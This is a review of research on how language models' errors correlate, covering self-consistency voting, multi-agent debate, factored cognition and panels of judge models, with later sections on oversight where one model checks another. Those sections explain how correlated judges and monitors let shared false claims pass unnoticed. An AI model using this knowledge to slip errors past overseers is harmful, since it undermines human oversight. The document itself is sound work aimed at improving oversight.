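Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests how this affects voting, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off, so that each model's training and size are the same in both modes. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

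Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two are different, *C* is 6/20, or 30%. The average was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

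| Benchmark | 8B model, reasoning off | 8B model, on | 32B model, off | 32B model, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

A reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and those questions may be unusually misleading, which could explain part of the difference. But the pattern persisted in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions both modes got wrong at least twice. The tenth comparison, AMC with the larger model, had only seven such questions, so the jump from 16% to 59% is weak evidence.

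Reasoning also left fewer questions for a vote to get wrong, as the share on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi compared four models with reasoning and four without. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors in both groups. On the other benchmarks, it removed 16% with reasoning and 9% without. These results give developers no reason to avoid reasoning models, but the errors that remain are more likely to win a vote.

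In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether something other than a popular wrong answer makes samples agree. Five open models answered science and mathematics questions in four separate runs of 32 samples. The researchers used three runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. They compared the agreement in simulated wrong votes with the agreement in real wrong votes from the fourth run.

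The simulation reproduced all of the agreement in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Separate sampling from a fixed distribution should produce this result, so the match mainly confirms that the copies have no other source of shared error. It does not explain why a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than other wrong answers.

For three versions of GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. But 53 people collected those samples, each with their own prompts. A prompt can shift which answer is most frequent, just as shared instructions can for workers, so samples from one person's run may agree more than one would predict from other people's runs. Zhang and colleagues could not separate this explanation from a real difference between the models.

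Samples are independent only if the model restarts its reasoning each time. Some systems save money by repeatedly interrupting a single chain of reasoning to ask for the current answer, then stopping once several successive answers agree. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) examined 1,500 chains from a small model on mathematics problems. The first answer given three times in a row was right in only 50.5% of chains, while the final answer was right in 90.7% when the same chains ran to the end.

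### When to overrule the vote

Giving confident samples more weight is one way to overrule a wrong majority, but it has worked no better for samples from one model than Koriat's findings would suggest for people. Bahuguna found that when a Qwen sample disagreed with the most frequent answer, the model still typically gave its chosen answer letter at least 780 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

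In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared alternatives to majority voting on 150 competition-mathematics questions. Three open reasoning models answered each question 16 times, and the vote was right in 78.4% of cases. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 samples contained the right answer, so no method of choosing among them could have corrected the vote.

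Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the responses were more reasoning from the same model, at least five of the eight agreed on a new answer in only 1% of cases, and seven or more never did. This is unsurprising because the new samples came from the same answer distribution as the old ones.

Results were better when the model wrote eight programs to calculate the answer and Ma and Zhang ran them. Requiring six of the eight to agree corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none, while requiring only five corrected 2.8 but introduced 0.7. In a separate test with one of the models, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but asking the model to predict the output of the same programs changed no votes. This suggests that running the programs supplied something the model's reasoning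 lacked, although the changed votes involved only five questions.

### Copies that see each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise. The final answer is usually the majority answer after the last round. Debate often beats a single sample, but this is a weak test because a plain vote usually beats one too.

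Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate, using five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% accuracy with a plain vote on their first answers and 73.8% with the best form of debate. Most of that difference came from simple arithmetic, where debate lowered accuracy from 99% to 76%. The two methods were about equal on the other six benchmarks. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.4% with a vote and 69.9% with the best form of debate, and voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

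They explain the results with a model in which each copy keeps a running weight for every possible answer and adds one for each copy that gives it. Suppose a copy has weights of 7 for the right answer and 13 for wrong ones, so it answers correctly 35% of the time. It then sees the answer of another copy, which is also right 35% of the time. Its own chance of being right rises to 8/21 if that answer is right, and falls to 7/21 if it is wrong. On average it is

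$$0.35\times\frac{8}{21}+0.65\times\frac{7}{21}=0.35$$

Reading the other answer has not changed the copies' accuracy on average. But it has made their later answers correlated, so a vote after the debate can be less accurate than a vote on their original, independent answers. Frey and van de Rijt's groups had a similar problem when people saw earlier votes.

The calculation counts answers as votes and ignores the arguments and confidence behind them. Debate can help if copies can recognise a good argument, or if they give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves the claim about confidence, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which one strong correct response raises the others' expected accuracy. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), copies of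 Qwen3-4B did persistently better by debating than by voting, while copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate.

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same number of responses. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did this with 23 small open models, setting three copies that debated for three rounds against a vote over nine samples:

| Task | One sample | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
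|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on commonsense questions was statistically significant. Debate also required processing 3.4 times as much text, because each copy had to read what the others had written. Ferreira and colleagues first found debate 1.8 points behind overall, but much of the deficit disappeared when they fixed a technical fault that cut off long debates. The same fault may have affected earlier experiments that reported poor results.

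Debate can lower accuracy when copies follow the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model either debate or revise their answers alone. On difficult academic questions, debate raised the average agreement among copies of Qwen2.5-7B from 82% to 90% but lowered the team's accuracy from 66.7% to 60.7%. On hard arithmetic problems, the same model was more accurate after reading reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading the other copies' reasoning about the same problem (58.8%). Each copy saw only a shortened version of the others' reasoning, which may have made mistakes harder to spot.

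Newer models may be less easily swayed. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 versions, discuss opinion questions. The models ended with their initial answer more than 92% of the time. Since these questions have no correct answer, the result does not show whether the models would accept a valid correction.

### Splitting a hard question among copies

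Factored cognition is a proposal to answer a hard question by splitting it into many small ones, giving each to a separate copy of a model, and combining the results. Other copies can check the work. Repeating and checking each step protects the final answer against random errors, but not against errors built into the model.

Suppose a question splits into 20 parts, and the final answer is right only if every part is. On 1% of parts, the model always gives the same wrong answer. On the rest, each copy of the model is wrong 4% of the time, independently of the others. With one copy per part, all 20 parts are right only 36% of the time. Having five copies vote on each part raises this to 81%. But even an unlimited number of copies could not raise it above 82%, because voting cannot correct the parts that every copy gets wrong.

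Having one copy of a model check another's answer has the same limitation as voting if both copies rely on the same error. If the model has wrongly learned that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, approval from ten copies provides no more evidence than approval from one.

Splitting the question can still remove some built-in errors, because it changes what the model has to answer. A model that usually gets a long problem wrong may get each step right, much as workers who cannot name a dog's breed can describe its nose. Checks can also use evidence that the first copy did not, such as a program's output or a source's text. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped a judge most clearly when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information.

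## Panels of different AI models and their use in oversight

A judge panel is a group of language models that vote on whether an output is correct or good. Developers use such panels to grade other models, select training data and check answers before users see them. Copies of one model share its built-in errors, so a developer who wants independent votes may use models from several companies. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how independent their votes are.

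### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

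Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, but accuracy mattered more. According to a regression on the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

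Some of these matches may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key can produce agreement between models that have little else in common, and this affects a vote in the same way as agreement caused by similarities between the models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar models are by comparing the probabilities they give to each option and adjusting for their accuracy. It finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

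Li and Hai measured latent correlation in 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking maths solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Samples from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Open models from different families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) averaged about 0.6. At that correlation, a majority vote among models with 80% accuracy would have an error rate of at least about 14%, however many models voted.

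Samples from the same model were almost perfectly correlated partly because the task had the models give a verdict of about one word, with little chance to reason their way to different answers. When five of the models reasoned first on a fact-checking task, this correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

The 28 models included eight commercial ones, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On items they should have rejected, their average latent correlation was 0.78 for misconceptions and 0.90 for fact-checking. When they reasoned first, the averages were 0.76 and 0.84, but these differences could be due to chance. Li and Hai could estimate the correlation for only a few pairs of these models, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results give no sign that newer models err more independently.

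Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation comes from events that nobody could predict. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so two forecasters who both sensibly say 60% will have identical errors whatever happens. The models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and combining their forecasts would not remove a bias they all share.

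### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, and Kohli treated the most frequent human label as correct. Two parts consist of sentence pairs, and in the third the task is to choose which of two hypotheses is a better explanation. Kohli also tested the models on RewardBench, where they picked the better of two responses to a prompt.

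Kohli estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. Kohli measured how often each judge gave each answer, depending on which answer was correct, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same error rates but no other connection between their votes, and took the majority vote.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best judge right | Panel right | Panel right if independent |
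|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, first set of sentence pairs | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| ChaosNLI, second set of sentence pairs | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| ChaosNLI, explanations | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the ChaosNLI datasets, the panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulation. On the first set, the average error correlation was 0.39, so no number of similar judges could provide more than the equivalent of 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

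Kohli attributes only 7% of the gap on the first dataset to difficult items, but measures difficulty by disagreement among people. An item that people agree on can still mislead most models, and the simulation counts those errors as dependence between judges. The judges' errors may therefore be independent on any given item, but that would not make their majority vote more accurate.

Ambiguous items are unlikely to be the main reason the judges did poorly, though they could make the judges look worse than they are. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. The errors also have a clear pattern. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and about half of those mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily.

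Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or adding randomness barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges for written reasoning lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9. Keeping only the best judge from each company also lowered it, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. The Dawid-Skene model and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even though the weighted vote used gold labels to set the weights. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on the explanations. Kohli expects methods such as CARE, which model biases that judges share, to have the same limit, but did not test CARE.

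Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the ChaosNLI datasets. These figures imply an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison probably understates how correlated human errors are. Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the human answers, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across items. The gold labels also came from the human majority, so a misconception that most people share would count as the correct answer.

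Panels of other models have similar limits. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three tasks and found that 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes, slightly less than Kohli's panel of nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were worth 3.5 votes. In that study, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models therefore reduces the correlation, but most of the extra votes still add little.

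### A vote compared with its best member

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge across six datasets. The panel was also less biased towards outputs from its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much.

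*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, combined 21 judges made by giving several models different prompts. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was more accurate than any single judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model family helped more than adding a prompt.

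Other studies found that a vote beats a typical member but loses to the best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found the same order in groups of five models:

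| Test | Average member right | Vote right | Best member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Several benchmarks, five models | 65.5% | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| First set of sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, nine models | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote rejects the correct answer when only a minority chooses it. Some of the hardest questions were unfair. For example, two were about a document that the models had not received, and another had an error in one of its options.

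When the models on a panel differ widely in accuracy, a vote is hard-pressed to beat the best single model, because several weak models can outvote a strong one. The least accurate model in the Colombian test was right only 57.7% of the time. But removing weak models does not guarantee a worthwhile gain. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed ten panels of three from their five best small judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone.

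*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. A vote of 12 models was right 88.0% of the time and cost 10.2 times as much as the best model, which was right 88.3% of the time. The best possible committee of four reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost, but finding it required testing every combination against the correct answers.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested thousands of combinations of three models. The majority vote beat the best single model in about 10% of combinations on a set of academic questions, 5% on a test of misconceptions and under 1% on questions that need several steps of reasoning. This comparison slightly favours the best model, because the study used the same questions to choose that model and to score the vote.

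A developer cannot know which model is best without gold labels or evidence from a similar task. For a fairer comparison, the study of five-model groups chose the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. That member still beat the vote by more than six percentage points. On Colombian law, 305 questions were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than each of the other models, but not enough to rank the next three.

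The best model for one task may also be a poor choice for another. Among Laddha and colleagues' 16 judges, the one that was best at deciding whether an answer was right ranked only ninth at scoring conversations. A developer without relevant gold labels might reasonably use a panel to avoid depending on one badly chosen model. In the Colombian test, the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models.

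Majority voting also improves models' agreement with people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the majority vote of several models agreed with individual human coders more than the average model did, by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Taking the majority vote of the human coders raised agreement with individual models by 0.08.

In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) took a vote of three methods for deciding whether a speaker at a council meeting was an official or a member of the public. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different examples and different amounts of the surrounding audio, so the vote did not test a mix of models. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best single method, a difference that could be due to chance.

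### When no model has the right answer

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked at how often every model fails on the same question. If this happens on a share *β* of questions, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − *β* of them. This limit applies to voting and to routers, which choose a model for each question.

Chen gave 330 competition-mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. A Gaussian model fitted to the latent correlation of every pair predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. The gap illustrates that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole group is wrong. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 8%.

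The limit can be high even when a developer has no way to reach it. On a set of hard academic questions, the best of 15 models answered 85% correctly, while 97% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. On an easier mixture of questions, these figures were 92.3% and 96.7%. Chen tested four routers on the easier mixture, each of which chose a model from the question alone. The best router closed about 9% of the gap between the two figures, which could be due to chance. The wording of a question apparently contains little information about which strong model will answer it correctly.

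Chen also found that a group of different models beat repeated samples from one model when the models were equally good. This supports mixing models as long as the developer doesn't have to add much weaker ones to get variety.

The newest models in Chen's study and in Li and Hai's are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while Kohli's panel used older models. Companies have since released stronger models, which may fail on fewer questions. Higher accuracy alone would not make their remaining errors independent, and Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data suggest that those errors may overlap more.

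### False agreement between two overseers

Oversight often means having one model check another's work and asking a person to look only when they disagree. This misses every error the two models share. Scores can also be misleading when a judge model uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model it grades is right on 60%, with both right on 55%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge marks the 55% both got right as correct, plus another 9% where they gave the same wrong answer, so the graded model scores 64% instead of 60%.

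A model stronger than the judge gets too low a score, because the judge marks the model's correct answers wrong whenever its own answers are wrong. Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions, the model and judge are both right on 76%, and both are wrong on 6%. If the judge also accepts wrong answers that match its own, and these add 3.6 points, the model scores 79.6%. Kim and colleagues found both patterns in real leaderboard data, with the largest overestimates often going to models related to the judge.

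*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also studies weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels. This works less well when the two models are similar, because the labels then give the stronger model less new information.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *r* is their error correlation on those claims, the rate of false agreement is

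$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The rate at which two models both accept a false claim is the rate that independent errors would produce plus an amount due to the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of them, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 8% also reduces it to 3.3%.

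A more varied pair can therefore be a worse choice if its members are less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

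Part of this disappointing result came from two families with only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one point with the first type of probe and made no difference with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

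### Finding shared errors without gold labels

Gorbett and colleagues propose a consistency check that can reveal some false agreements without gold labels. The developer writes pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asks two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have agreed on a false one.

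Suppose the models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true claim. The check proves that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. It misses the other four, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent and don't show which claim is true.

The check is therefore useful for proving that two models share errors, but passing it does not show that they are reliable. The check detected between 30% and 78% of false agreements in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset, after correction for the models' tendency to say "yes" too often. A model trained to be consistent could pass easily and still repeat a misconception. The check also does not work if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

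Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. Of the 10% ranked most likely to be false, between 31% and 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of all jointly accepted claims. The ranking could help a person decide what to review, but the detector needed gold labels for training and performed much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

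### Choosing members and voting rules

A developer with gold labels can use them to choose a more diverse panel. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The new panels scored 25% to 56% higher on the paper's diversity measure and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can improve a panel if it correctly judges items on which the stronger judges make the same mistake.

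Gold labels can also help a developer decide how many votes to require for approval. Li and Hai scored panels by adding the share of good items they rejected to the share of bad items they approved, weighting each mistake by how common and serious it was. A simple majority scored 60.25, where lower is better. Choosing the threshold to suit the seriousness of each mistake, while assuming independent errors, reduced the score to 52.50. Accounting for the correlations reduced it further to 50.77, so most of the benefit came from considering the seriousness of the mistakes.

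A program that uses the item's content as well as the votes may do better than any fixed weights. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) had three models check companies' reports against international accounting standards. On 8,837 items where the models disagreed, a majority vote scored 0.671 out of 1 and the best model scored 0.713. A classifier trained to combine the models' answers using the item's content scored 0.817. Chen's routers may have gained so little because they chose a model before seeing any answers. But the accounting result covers only disputed items, and a classifier used only when models disagree would not correct their unanimous mistakes.

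*JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when the judges on a panel are likely to miss the same altered fact. It checks approvals with a high estimated risk against source documents, even if the judges agree, because a source can contradict a false claim that every judge accepts.
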